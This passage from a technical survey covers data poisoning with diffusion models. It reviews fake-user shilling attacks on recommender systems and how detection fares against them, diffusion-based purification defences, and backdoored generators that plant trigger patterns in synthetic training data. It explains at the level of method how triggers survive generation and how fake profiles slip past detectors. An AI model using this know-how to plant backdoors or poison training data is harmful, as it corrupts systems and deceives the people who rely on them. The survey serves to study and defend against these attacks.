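L_disp = log E[exp(−‖m_i − m_j‖² / τ)],

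where m_i and m_j are the denoising network's internal features for two different users, E averages over pairs, and τ sets how far the repulsion reaches. A pair with identical features contributes exp(0) = 1 to the average, and a pair that lies far apart contributes almost nothing, so training pushes the users apart.

To turn an embedding back into a profile, DLDA scores every item against it and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The number kept varies at random from one fake user to the next. DLDA then adds the target items to every profile, so the diffusion model affects only which other items appear.

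### Effect on the rankings

Liu and colleagues tested ToDA on MovieLens-100K, FilmTrust (film ratings from 1,508 users) and Gowalla (visits to places by 29,858 users). They added 50 fake users to each dataset, equal to 5.3%, 3.3% and 0.17% of the real users respectively. The attacker had a random quarter of the data and no access to the recommender under attack. The recommenders tested were matrix factorisation, which multiplies embeddings as described above; NCF, which uses a neural network instead; and LightGCN, which passes embeddings along the graph of users and items.

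The table gives the hit ratio, which is the percentage of users with the target in their top ten. The earlier generative methods are AUSH and Leg-UP, both GANs by Lin and colleagues, and GSPAttack, which trains its generator against a surrogate recommender.

| Dataset | Victim | Random profiles | Best earlier generative method | ToDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | Matrix factorisation | 7.11 | 10.43 (GSPAttack) | 11.56 |
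| MovieLens-100K | LightGCN | 8.23 | 9.14 (AUSH) | 9.71 |
| MovieLens-100K | NCF | 7.08 | 9.46 (Leg-UP) | 10.16 |
| FilmTrust | Matrix factorisation | 18.99 | 19.43 (Leg-UP) | 19.66 |
| FilmTrust | LightGCN | 18.26 | 19.76 (GSPAttack) | 19.83 |
| FilmTrust | NCF | 18.95 | 19.39 (GSPAttack) | 19.97 |
| Gowalla | Matrix factorisation | 1.88 | 2.62 (GSPAttack) | 2.70 |
| Gowalla | LightGCN | 2.34 | 2.75 (GSPAttack) | 2.94 |
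| Gowalla | NCF | 3.96 | 5.01 (GSPAttack) | 5.62 |

ToDA outperforms the other attacks in every comparison, but usually by a small margin. Its largest lead on MovieLens-100K is about eleven more users out of 943. There are no results for a recommender without an attack, so the figures compare the attacks but don't show how far any of them moved the target.

The FilmTrust results deserve little weight. In the January 2024 version of *ToDA*, the attack scored 19.31%, 19.46% and 19.59% on the three victims, below the best rival each time. The July version gives the higher figures in the table. It also describes a different training and test split, which should have changed every result. Yet the rivals' scores, and ToDA's scores on the other datasets, are exactly the same in both versions.

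Qiao and colleagues do report results without an attack. They used MovieLens-100K, the larger MovieLens-1M with 6,038 users, and Douban, a Chinese collection with 2,848 users. They attacked five recommenders based on the graph of users and items, using fake users equal to 1% of the real ones. Each cell gives the hit ratio, in percent, for unpopular target items in a list of 50 with no attack, with AUSH and with DLDA.

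| Victim | MovieLens-100K | MovieLens-1M | Douban |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGCF | 0.57 / 1.77 / 2.06 | 0.04 / 0.32 / 0.83 | 0.02 / 0.26 / 0.80 |
| LightGCN | 1.01 / 1.58 / 2.20 | 0.02 / 0.26 / 0.30 | 0.01 / 0.25 / 0.29 |
| SimGCL | 2.90 / 3.53 / 3.89 | 0.01 / 0.36 / 0.39 | 0.01 / 1.78 / 2.12 |
| EGCF | 2.69 / 2.80 / 2.95 | 0.05 / 0.37 / 0.43 | 0.00 / 0.70 / 1.82 |
| LightCCF | 3.43 / 3.53 / 3.67 | 0.01 / 0.57 / 0.59 | 0.02 / 0.58 / 0.91 |

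DLDA has the highest hit ratio in all fifteen settings, including against rivals that the table leaves out. Some of the relative gains are very large. Qiao and colleagues highlight a 113% improvement over the best rival on MovieLens-1M with NGCF, where DLDA's hit ratio was 0.83% and the rival's was 0.39%. The difference is about 27 more users, out of 6,038, with a target item in their list of 50. The comparison omits ToDA, so the claim that DLDA improves on it remains untested.

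A second published measure, NDCG, is higher when the target ranks higher. It is zero for a user whose list contains no target and at most 1 for anyone else, so its average can't exceed the share of users who see a target (the hit ratio). But the published NDCG often exceeds the hit ratio on MovieLens-1M and Douban. With LightGCN on MovieLens-1M, for example, DLDA's NDCG is 1.12% and its hit ratio is 0.30%. At least one of the two measures must therefore follow an unusual definition.

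### Detecting the fake users

Liu and colleagues ran an existing detector on the poisoned datasets. It found 52% of ToDA's fake users on MovieLens-100K, 48% on FilmTrust and 53% on Gowalla, close to its results for GSPAttack. On MovieLens-100K, only 4.7% of the accounts it flagged were fake, and since about 5% of all accounts were fake, picking accounts at random would have worked about as well. The detector did no better against profiles with randomly chosen items, so this test can't show that ToDA's profiles are realistic.

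Qiao and colleagues used seven measures of how normal the fake users look, all on MovieLens-100K. By the paper's own scoring, AUSH beats DLDA on five of them. That scoring rewards fake users for lying as close as possible to the centre of the real population, but real users don't all lie there:

| | Real users | AUSH | DLDA without the spreading term | DLDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the centre | 1.63 | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.13 |
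| Variance of that distance | 0.345 | 0.005 | 0.026 | 0.029 |

DLDA's fake users are somewhat more like real ones than AUSH's in both respects, but the variance of their distances is only a twelfth of that among real users. The spreading term also accounts for little of the improvement over AUSH. A defender might find the fake users by looking for groups of suspiciously average accounts, much as the server in federated learning detected VagueGAN because its updates were so similar.

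The samples are also very small, since one percent of the 942 users in this version of the dataset is nine. One set of published averages consists of whole numbers divided by nine, which fits a sample of that size. The measures are scores without a cut-off, so they don't show how many of the nine profiles a working detector would catch.

Profiles can also escape detection because they nearly copy real ones. *DIFshilling* (2025) describes a diffusion attack that adds noise directly to the ratings of active users, removes it and gives the target item the top rating. The attack uses little noise to preserve each user's taste. With the published settings, the noise after all ten steps has a standard deviation of about 0.0007, on a scale where the top rating is 5. On MovieLens-100K and FilmTrust, the detector found fewer of its fake users than of those from rival attacks, but plain copies of the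 same real profiles might have done as well. The attack was less effective on large, sparse datasets, and on one of them it failed to raise the target item's hit ratio in one of the victim recommenders.

Le, Sitkrongwong and colleagues use diffusion defensively, to make recommenders more resistant to fake users, in *An Adversarial Model with Diffusion for Robust Recommendation against Shilling Attack*.

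### What offline tests leave out

In all these tests, the researchers trained a recommender on a fixed dataset containing the fake users and counted how often the target item appeared in its recommendations. On a live service, an attacker has to create the accounts and enter the ratings. The service can check when an account was opened, which device it uses and how fast it rates items, none of which appears in a table of zeros and ones. Lin and colleagues add that some shops accept ratings only from buyers, so the attacker may have to buy every item in a fake profile.

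The attacker also needs data, and ToDA and DLDA both assume access to a quarter of all interactions. Lin and colleagues consider even full access reasonable because many sites show users' ratings publicly. *Spattack* (2025) argues that such assumptions are often unrealistic because services may keep the records private or spread them across many places. How much data an attacker can get probably depends on the service.

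Live recommenders also use data other than interactions. Wang and Du (2025), in *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles*, point out that existing attacks do not fully address systems that use additional features of users or items. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) makes a similar point about written reviews, which ratings-only profiles lack. Lin and colleagues note that services often combine several models and update them frequently, whereas each offline test attacks one model trained once.

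The tests also stop before anyone sees a recommendation. A target item ranked 45th may never appear on screen, and if users see it but ignore it, the next update may lower its rank again. Offline results therefore don't show how many sales an attack would bring or how long its effect would last.

Shilling is a documented problem. Lin and colleagues cite successful experiments on YouTube, Google Search, Amazon and Yelp, and reports from Sony, Amazon and eBay of real attacks. All of these predate the diffusion methods, so they don't show that diffusion makes shilling more dangerous in practice. Newer work doesn't show this either. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses language-model agents, but it still tests them offline on public data and doesn't compare them with ToDA or DLDA.

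## Removing poison by noising and denoising, 2024 to 2026

When a diffusion model adds a little noise to a sample and then removes it, the result is close to the original. *DIFshilling* used this to keep its fake users plausible. Defenders of image classifiers use it to remove poison, a method called diffusion purification. They noise and denoise every training image, as SDEdit does with a painting, then train the classifier on the results. Unlike spectral signatures and similar filters, purification doesn't require them to identify the poisoned images. It does require access to the training images, which the server in federated learning lacks. The server relies instead on robust aggregation, which limits the influence of unusual updates.

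### How much noise to add

Too little noise leaves the poison in place, and too much erases the details that the classifier needs. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *ECLIPSE*, prove that noise always brings poisoned data closer to clean data. Let p_t and q_t be the distributions of poisoned and clean images after noising to step t, and let D_KL be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Treating t as continuous, they show that

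d/dt D_KL(p_t ‖ q_t) = −½ · g(t)² · E‖∇ log p_t − ∇ log q_t‖² ≤ 0,

where g(t) sets how fast the noise enters and E averages over the noisy poisoned images. The difference shrinks for as long as the two scores disagree.

The proof also applies to differences other than poison. If p_t describes 7s and q_t describes 1s, the same formula shows that noise steadily erases the difference between the digits. The theorem therefore doesn't identify a noise level that removes the poison and keeps the picture. *NADD* (2026) raises a similar problem, that purifying a test image may produce a realistic image of a different class.

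The best noise level also depends on the attack. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested three levels against eight attacks meant to ruin a classifier's accuracy. For the attack that was hardest to remove, the classifier's accuracy was 55% after purifying from step 50, 83% from step 100 and 84% from step 150. For another attack, which light noise already removed, accuracy fell from 88% at step 50 to 84% at step 150. Step 100 gave the best average accuracy.

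*DataElixir* (Zhou, Lv and colleagues, 2023) finds backdoors by tracking how a classifier's labels change as images are purified. It trains the classifier on the suspect data, puts each training image through five rounds of noising to step 150 and denoising, and records how the classifier labels the intermediate images. If a picture of a bird has a trigger in the corner and the label "airplane", the classifier labels it an airplane until the trigger disappears, then a bird. If many images with the same label change in this way, that label is probably the attacker's target. DataElixir replaces those images with purified versions and corrects their labels.

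Noising and denoising reduced the average attack success rate to 1.5% across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, with 93% accuracy on clean images. But when Zhou and colleagues trained the denoiser on images containing the same trigger, the attack success rate was 99.8%, presumably because the denoiser had learned to treat the trigger as a normal part of a picture. The defense therefore requires a trustworthy denoiser, and *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) shows that an attacker can tamper with one.

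### A certificate for small changes

*Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) gives a mathematical guarantee for purification by adapting randomised smoothing, a method that protects classifiers against altered test images.

The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every training image, denoises the images, trains a classifier and records its answer for one test image. Repeating this with fresh noise, perhaps 1,000 times, produces a vote. Suppose each classifier gives the leading answer with probability p. An attacker who changes the training data by a distance r shifts the centre of the cloud of possible noisy datasets by r. The old and new clouds overlap so much that the probability of the leading answer can't fall below

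Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. The answer keeps its majority as long as this exceeds one half, which means that

r < σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Denoising and training happen after the noise is added, so they can't restore any of the attacker's influence that the noise removed. The guarantee therefore holds for any training method, and for any denoiser that the attacker hasn't influenced.

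The guaranteed distance r is small. If all 1,000 classifiers agree, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, so with σ = 0.25, r can be about 0.6. This limit applies to the combined changes to all the training images, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Changing every value in one CIFAR-10 image by two brightness levels gives a distance of 0.43. A change of 16 levels, the limit in the main experiments, gives 3.48 for one image and about 78 for the 500 images that the attacker may alter, because the combined distance is the square root of the sum of the squared distances for each image.

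The certificate also assumes the attacker only alters existing images and doesn't change their labels. It doesn't cover backdoors, because a trigger changes the test image as well. It guarantees only that the vote would have been the same without the poison, so the prediction can still be wrong.

In practice, denoising stopped attacks far larger than the certificate covers, and a single training run could be enough. The table gives attack success and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, when the attacker knows the victim's network. Bullseye Polytope is a targeted attack on victims who fine-tune an existing network. In the other two attacks, the victim trains from scratch. The step numbers come from applying the study's formula σ² = (1 − ᾱ_t) / ᾱ_t to the standard schedule.

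| Noise σ | Approximate step | Bullseye Polytope: success / accuracy | *Witches' Brew*: success / accuracy | *Sleeper Agent*: success / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | | 100 / 93.5 | 65 / 92.3 | 35 / 92.4 |
| 0.1 | 27 | 0 / 93.3 | 9 / 86.5 | 17 / 86.1 |
| 0.25 | 73 | 0 / 92.7 | 3 / 71.9 | 8 / 73.0 |
| 0.5 | 145 | 1 / 90.8 | 9 / 46.0 | 9.5 / 47.0 |
| 1.0 | 259 | 0 / 87.6 | 7 / 41.3 | 10 / 39.7 |

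For fine-tuning, light noise removes the threat with almost no loss of accuracy. Training from scratch is harder to protect. The noise level that works best against *Witches' Brew* lowers accuracy by 20 points, and stronger noise gives no further protection. A classifier with 46% accuracy that spread its mistakes evenly over the other nine classes would give the attacker's answer 6% of the time without any poison, so much of the attack's remaining "success" is probably ordinary error.

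Part of the accuracy loss may come from Hong and colleagues' use of a single denoising step. This step estimates the clean image as an average of possible images, so the result gets blurrier as the noise increases. A single step is faster than the usual hundreds, which *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) argues make diffusion impractical for large training sets. That paper instead uses a GAN-based network that represents each image using a limited set of codes.

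The results also depend on how the experiment limits the attacker. In the table, the attacker can change each colour value by at most 16 levels. Hong and colleagues also tested attacks that limit only the overall size of the change to an image, so the attacker can concentrate the change on fewer pixels. Under this limit, noise of σ = 0.1 lowered the success rate of *Witches' Brew* only from 71% to 54%, and the success rate of *Sleeper Agent* rose from 40.5% to 66.5%. At σ = 0.25, the rates were 10% and 19.5%.

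Hong and colleagues consider their defence the most effective available, but in their own comparison FrieNDs, an earlier defence that adds specially computed noise during training, did slightly better against both attacks on training from scratch. With FrieNDs, those attacks succeeded 8% and 14% of the time, and accuracy stayed above 87%. However, FrieNDs has no certificate, and the Bullseye Polytope attack still succeeded against it 10% of the time.

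To recover some accuracy, they also tried training on the tampered images for a few epochs before switching to the denoised ones. They argue that the guarantee still holds, but this is doubtful because the classifier has then seen the poison without any noise. Starting from a network trained on a separate dataset avoids this problem. At σ = 0.25, this raised accuracy against *Witches' Brew* from 72% to 79% and reduced attack success to zero, but did not change accuracy against *Sleeper Agent*.

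None of the seven attacks in the study was designed to survive denoising. Hong and colleagues attribute the gap between the certificate and the results to weak current attacks, an overly cautious certificate, or both. The study also didn't include GDP, whose guided starting images may carry some of the poison in the visible picture.

### Training the denoiser on a small clean set

Like GDP's attacker, a defender with a private collection of images may find no suitable public diffusion model. The defender then has to train one, and the only data available may be poisoned. ECLIPSE is designed for this situation, and defends against untargeted attacks that slightly alter every training image without changing the labels. The classifier can easily predict the labels from these alterations, so it learns little about the images' content and does badly on clean test images.

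Wang, Hu and colleagues assume that the defender has a few clean images from the same source. For CIFAR-10 they use 2,000, equal to 4% of the training set. They enlarge this set by copying it, then train a diffusion model on it from scratch. After purification, they turn a random 40% of the images grey and add a little noise to all of them. Turning images grey helps against poison made of smooth colour shifts, which fades slowly under noise.

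The table gives test accuracy in percent for a ResNet-18 classifier. The CIFAR-10 average covers nine attacks, and the ImageNet average covers three. Adversarial training means training on images altered to confuse the classifier. AVATAR is an earlier diffusion purifier.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, poisoned | CIFAR-10, clean | ImageNet, poisoned | ImageNet, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 95.0 | 39.3 | 72.1 |
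| AVATAR | 61.1 | Not reported | 57.2 | 72.3 |
| Adversarial training | 75.6 | 89.6 | 55.8 | 66.8 |
| JPEG compression | 79.5 | 85.2 | 60.5 | 66.2 |
| ECLIPSE | 83.7 | 90.4 | 60.4 | 67.0 |

ECLIPSE recovers most of the accuracy lost to poisoning on CIFAR-10, but it lowers accuracy by about five points if the data is clean. On ImageNet, it protects against poison no better than JPEG compression, which needs neither clean images nor a diffusion model.

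ECLIPSE also relies only partly on diffusion. Averaged over eight of the CIFAR-10 attacks, accuracy was 60% with purification alone, 70% with only the grey images and extra noise, and 84% with all three. The published scores for purification alone are identical to AVATAR's on all eight attacks, so Wang, Hu and colleagues may have tested AVATAR with their own denoiser, which was trained on 2,000 images. AVATAR was designed for a denoiser trained on the full clean dataset.

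The number of clean images had only a small effect on average accuracy, which was 81.9% with a clean set of 2%, 83.8% with 4%, 83.2% with 6% and 80.8% with 8%. Most of the drop at 8% came from the same attack that needed more noise. The drop may have occurred because a better denoiser restores more fine detail, including some of the poison.

The source of the clean images may matter more. Wang, Hu and colleagues consider it crucial that these images match the training data, but they didn't test any that don't. Zhou and colleagues tested mismatched images with DataElixir, and a denoiser trained on faces still removed backdoors from CIFAR-10, though accuracy fell to about 90%. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers removing backdoors from finished models, and reports that success varied greatly with the type of clean dataset. The defender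 also needs some way of knowing that the clean set is clean.

Wang, Hu and colleagues designed one attack specifically against ECLIPSE, and accuracy stayed at 83%. The attack used a classifier built from the denoiser's architecture but didn't simulate the noising and denoising, so a stronger attack may be possible. They also acknowledge that ECLIPSE is less effective against attacks that don't limit the size of their changes.

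### Realistic objects and generated images

A red flower on a dog is a large, ordinary object, so it should survive noise about as well as the dog does. Nothing in a denoiser's training on natural photographs would lead it to remove the flower.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, tested several defences against the attack by Wang, Chen and colleagues that inserts such objects. They cleaned the test images shown to an already backdoored model, but not the training data. The table gives their results, in percent, on a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

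| Defence | What it does to a test image | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 91.6 | 84.2 |
| ShrinkPad | Shrinks it and pads the edges | 58.9 | 68.5 |
| ZIP | Degrades it, then restores it with a diffusion model | 41.2 | 66.9 |
| TRIM | Repaints suspicious regions | 5.1 | 78.7 |

ZIP more than halved attack success, a better result than expected from the argument about the flower. This may be because the backdoor partly relied on faint traces left by the image editor, which purification can erase. But the attack still worked two times in five, and clean accuracy fell by 17 points.

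Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's TRIM uses diffusion more selectively. It divides the image into regions, repaints them one at a time with Stable Diffusion, and runs the classifier on each version. If the prediction changes, TRIM treats the region as a possible trigger and repaints it in the final image. It skips regions that cover more than a quarter of the image, because these usually show the main subject. It might therefore miss a large trigger in the foreground, like those in the text-only images of Yang and colleagues.

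The exact figures for ZIP call for caution because two studies got very different results. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found that a faint-overlay attack still succeeded 88% of the time after ZIP was applied. *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) tested ZIP against the same type of attack, apparently on the same ten classes, and measured a 4.6% success rate. The studies used different networks and poisoning rates, and the size of the gap shows that a purifier's score can depend heavily on the setup.

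SemPurify also cleans test images. It blurs the picture, then restores it with a text-to-image model guided by a list of what the picture shows. The most object-like trigger in its tests was a cartoon elephant blended into the whole photograph at 10% strength. Against this trigger, SemPurify cut attack success from 84% to 6%, and ZIP cut it to 16%. But a faint elephant is closer to a pixel pattern than to a real object in the scene. If the trigger were a red flower in a photo of a dog, the list would probably include "flower", and the model would then restore the flower along with the dog.

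Purification did much worse on poisoned images that a diffusion model had generated from the start. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested DataElixir against their own attack on small versions of three datasets. Attack success fell from 98% to 78% on CIFAR-10, from 72% to 51% on ImageNet and from 98% to 82% on a collection of celebrity faces. The attack adds its trigger partway through generation, so the trigger has already been through many denoising steps, which may be why further denoising leaves so much of it. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a similar problem at test time, when current defences handle misleading images generated directly by a diffusion model less well than small changes to real photographs.

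Neither direct test applies purification to training photographs with an inserted object. Removing the object would usually not be enough, because most attacks that use such photographs also change the labels. A beagle without its red flower would still be labelled "Maltese dog", so the defender would also have to correct the label, as DataElixir does.

### Checking where an image came from

A developer could instead try to keep generated images out of the training set. Detectors of synthetic images are usually classifiers trained on real and generated images. They rely on statistical traces that differ between generators, so a detector can miss images from a generator that was not in its training data. Even a perfect detector would not catch the poison of Geiping and colleagues or Dao and colleagues, which consists of real photographs with altered pixels.

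A bigger difficulty is that many synthetic training images are legitimate, because developers generate them when they have too few photographs. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Xiang and colleagues, the training set has 1,000 photographs and 4,000 generated images, of which about 100 are poisoned. A perfect detector of synthetic images would flag all 4,000, and discarding them would remove about 39 clean images for every poisoned one. A purified photograph may also look synthetic, because it has passed through a diffusion model, so developers should run the detector before purifying.

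Another approach is to check provenance records. Under the C2PA standard, a camera or editing program can attach a signed statement of how it produced a file. The signature shows who vouches for the statement and whether the file has changed since, but not whether the image is safe to train on. A genuine photograph of a chair with a tennis ball on it can have a valid record and still be labeled "dog" in the dataset. Many ordinary images have no record, often because a website removed it during upload, so accepting only signed images would exclude much of the web.

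A simpler record, a hash of each image, helps when attackers buy expired domains, which is the route into web-scale collections that *SAGE* cites. A hash is a short code computed from the image file. If a collection's list of web addresses includes these hashes, anyone who downloads the collection later can detect replaced images. The check would also reject harmless copies that a website has resized or compressed, and it can't detect images that were already poisoned when the list was made.

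## Hidden triggers in synthetic training data, 2023 to 2026

Developers with too few photographs often generate more, a practice called generative data augmentation. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data-Chain Backdoor* that many of them download a public diffusion model for this without checking it. Most attackers have to make poisoned samples and get them into someone else's training set, but when the generator has been tampered with, the victim does both. Suppose a victim generates 5,000 pictures of airplanes and correctly labels them "airplane". If the generator puts the same faint pattern on each one, a classifier trained on them can learn to predict "airplane" whenever the pattern is present.

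The studies differ in how much control the attacker has. Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, consider an outsider who can only poison a generator's training images. Lu and colleagues and Aiken, Branco and colleagues (2026), the latter in *TEMPO-Diffusion*, assume that the attacker trains and publishes the generator. In the study by Xiang and colleagues, the attacker interferes with the generation of individual images.

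### How a class becomes tied to a trigger

In the simplest form of their attack, Lu and colleagues add a trigger to the training images of one class, leave the labels unchanged and train the diffusion model as usual, by minimising the conditional loss.

That loss is a squared error, so the network's estimate of the clean image is the average of all the images of class y that could lie behind x_t. Suppose the trigger is a fixed pattern δ. Write each training image as u + s·δ, where u is the image without the pattern, and s is 1 if the attacker added the pattern and 0 if not. The ideal estimate is then

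x̂_0 = E[u | x_t, y] + π · δ,

where π is the probability that the image behind x_t carries the pattern.

If every airplane in the training set carries the pattern, π is 1 for that class, and the estimate contains the whole pattern even when x_t is pure noise. For the other classes, π is 0. The model learns the pattern as it would any regular feature of airplanes, such as wings. If only half of the airplanes carry it, π starts at one half and moves towards 0 or 1 as the model removes noise. A perfect model would then put the pattern on half of its airplanes.

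Classifier-free guidance can raise that share because it exaggerates whatever sets a class apart. With ten equal classes and the pattern on half of the airplanes, π starts at 0.05 for the empty label, which covers all ten classes. At guidance strength w, the first estimate contains the pattern at

(1 + w) · 0.5 − w · 0.05 = 0.5 + 0.45w

times its normal strength. At w = 1 this is 0.95, so the estimate starts with nearly the full pattern instead of half of it. This calculation covers only the start of generation, but it suggests how a model could produce a trigger more often than its training data did.

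### Trigger amplification

Pan and colleagues measured such an increase and named it trigger amplification. They poisoned images as Gu and colleagues had, adding a trigger to images from other classes and relabelling them as the target class. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on two datasets. ImageNette has ten ImageNet classes, with "garbage truck" as the target, and Caltech15 has 15 classes of 200 photographs, with "binoculars" as the target. The trigger was either a small black-and-white square or a faint cartoon cat. They requested 1,000 images of the target class from each model and used classifiers to check each image for the trigger and for the right object.

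When they had poisoned 10% of the other classes' images in ImageNette, 73.4% of the generated "garbage trucks" carried the trigger. Comparing 73.4% with 10% would exaggerate the amplification, because every poisoned training image had the garbage-truck caption. The fairer baseline, which Pan and colleagues also use, is the share of triggered images among those with that caption:

p_target = p · N_other / (p · N_other + N_target),

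where p is the poisoned share of the other classes, N_other is the number of images in those classes and N_target is the number in the target class. With ten equal classes and p = 0.1, this is 0.9/1.9, or 47%. The table applies the formula to both datasets, treating ImageNette's classes as equal in size. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Share of other classes poisoned | Trigger in training images with the target caption | Trigger in generated images | Trigger and right object in generated images |
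|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 5 | 31 | 50.2 | 16.4 |
| ImageNette | 10 | 47 | 73.4 | 19.4 |
| Caltech15 | 5 | 41 | 90.4 | 37.6 |
| Caltech15 | 10 | 58 | 94.0 | 24.4 |

The trigger therefore became about 1.5 to 2.2 times as common. Most of the increase came from images that show the right object. In the 10% ImageNette test, the share of images with a trigger and the wrong object rose only from 47% to 54%. Another 19.4% of the generated images correctly showed garbage trucks but included the trigger, a combination that never occurred in the training data. The model had apparently learned the trigger as a separate feature of the caption and could add it to any content.

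Guidance probably contributes to the amplification. Pan and colleagues used strong guidance and found that stronger guidance amplified the trigger more, though it mattered less than the share of poisoned images. The trigger also became more common when they poisoned images without changing the labels.

Amplification can help a defender detect that training data is poisoned. Pan and colleagues ran three existing detectors on the poisoned training sets and on the same number of generated images. They measured the probability that a detector gives a random poisoned image a more suspicious score than a random clean one. This probability was higher for the generated images in all 54 comparisons, by 0.06 on average. On ImageNette, the largest increase was from 0.56 to 0.77. The defender would first have to train a diffusion model, which took Pan and colleagues about 24 hours on four graphics cards.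 The detectors would flag generated images, so the defender would still have to find the poisoned originals.

### More triggers but weaker backdoors

Pan and colleagues found that a classifier trained on the generated images had a weaker backdoor. The table gives their results, in percent, with 5% of the images poisoned. WaNet is a subtler trigger that slightly warps the picture.

| Dataset | Trigger | Attack success, poisoned originals | Attack success, generated images | Clean accuracy, generated images |
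|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | Square | 99.4 | 55.6 | 94.4 |
| ImageNette | Cartoon cat | 96.3 | 10.4 | 94.7 |
| ImageNette | WaNet | 99.8 | 3.4 | 91.9 |
| Caltech15 | Square | 99.8 | 9.6 | 89.2 |
| Caltech15 | Cartoon cat | 95.9 | 64.8 | 87.3 |
| Caltech15 | WaNet | 99.8 | 52.4 | 87.8 |

Pan and colleagues explain that a trigger does little harm on a correctly labelled image, such as one of a garbage truck, and that at low poisoning ratios most triggered images are correctly labelled. They present generation as a way to turn malicious data into benign data. With 1% of the images poisoned, the attack success rate on ImageNette was below 2% for all three triggers, but on Caltech15 it was 48% for the cartoon cat and 30% for WaNet.

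Correct labels cannot fully explain the drop in attack success. In the 5% ImageNette test with the square, about 34% of the generated target images had both the trigger and the wrong object, slightly more than the 31% in training. That should have been enough to teach the backdoor, yet attack success fell from 99.4% to 55.6%. The generated squares may have been imperfect copies that a trigger detector still recognised but that taught the classifier a slightly different trigger. This would not explain why the square worked better on one dataset and the cat on the other.

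Using generated data also lowers accuracy by five to twelve points, from above 98% with the poisoned originals. A developer would accept that loss only with good reason to suspect poisoning.

### A poisoned generator as a data supplier

Lu and colleagues designed their attack to pass on the backdoor while keeping the labels correct. On CIFAR-10 they trained diffusion models from scratch with a trigger on either all or half of the airplanes. They then trained classifiers on equal numbers of real and generated images, so when every generated airplane carried the trigger, 1 in 20 training images was poisoned. The table compares the attack success rates, in percent, with those of the same triggers added directly to real photographs.

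| Trigger | Real, all airplanes | Generated, all airplanes | Real, half | Generated, half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG (regular stripes) | 96.8 | 99.6 | 91.4 | 76.3 |
| LC (the method of Turner and colleagues) | 67.3 | 72.2 | 36.2 | 14.1 |
| Narcissus (optimised fine pattern) | 98.8 | 63.3 | 97.9 | 58.6 |
| COMBAT (fine pattern that varies by image) | 97.7 | 75.0 | 93.3 | 63.5 |
| U-COMBAT (one shared version of COMBAT) | 97.7 | 79.8 | 93.3 | 65.2 |

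When every training image of an airplane carried a trigger, the backdoors worked between 63% and nearly 100% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary images was about 94%, slightly higher than without the generated data, so the victim would probably be satisfied with the generator. In a test with only five real photographs per class, adding 800 generated images per class raised accuracy by more than ten points and also passed on the backdoor.

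The generator weakened the fine patterns much more than the stripes. Halving the number of triggered airplanes also weakened the attack more when the trigger passed through a generator. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the generator reproducing the trigger less consistently. That explanation fits the half-strength pattern in the ideal model's first estimates.

Aiken and colleagues show that a backdoor can work even if the generator reproduces its trigger inconsistently. They trained classifiers entirely on images from generators that put a magenta square on only some images of one class. When the labels were correct, 9% to 12% of that class's images carried the square, and the backdoor worked 96% of the time on CIFAR-10, 64% on a new set of Canadian and American road signs, and 28% on a set of German signs. With DDIM, the faster sampling method, these rates fell to 49%, 29% and 18%, although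 the square appeared about as often. Wrong labels made the backdoor more effective. In one test with the Canadian and American signs, it worked every time, even though fewer than 3% of the affected class's images carried the square.

Most of this evidence concerns images made by diffusion models. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the results apply to flow-based generators, which learn a continuous path from noise to data. *CLIP-guided Diffusion Model for Backdoor Generation in Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) extends the threat to synthetic motion-sensor data.

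### Why plain fine-tuning failed

Training a large generator from scratch takes a lot of computation. Lu and colleagues needed 393 hours of GPU time for a latent diffusion model covering 200 ImageNet classes. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on ten classes took one hour on a less powerful GPU. But plain fine-tuning with the COMBAT trigger gave an attack success rate of only 2.5%, so it barely created a backdoor. The classifier was 84% accurate, so evenly spread mistakes alone would have put nearly 2% of other images in the attacker's class.

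Lu and colleagues name three causes:

- Stable Diffusion's original training gives it strong expectations about images, which a short period of fine-tuning on a new, finely detailed pattern barely changes.
- The encoder's compression blurs or removes the pattern, so the diffusion model has little of it to learn, and the decoder may lose more.
- Denoising favours smooth images, so each step can weaken what remains of the pattern.

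The first cause fits a more general result in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025), which shows that diffusion models can learn broad structure orders of magnitude sooner than fine detail. An attacker who stops training early may therefore get a model that has learned the new pictures but not the pattern on them.

The other experiments by Lu and colleagues help to separate the causes. The CIFAR-10 generator used no compression or earlier training, but the U-COMBAT trigger still lost 18 points when generated images replaced poisoned photographs. The latent model trained from scratch on ImageNet added compression, and the trigger lost 23 points, falling from 74.5% to 51.6%. The stripes lost nine points on ImageNet and none on CIFAR-10. Because the datasets and classifiers also differed, these gaps are only a rough guide to the effect of compression.

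The fourth problem was that the plain fine-tuned model also put the trigger on images of other classes, and a trigger that appears in every class does not distinguish any of them. This leakage may explain much of the 2.5% result. A version of the attack with the researchers' other improvements but no leakage prevention had a success rate of 0.2%. The plain fine-tuned model's images were also poor, with an FID of 79, compared with 23 for a cleanly fine-tuned model.

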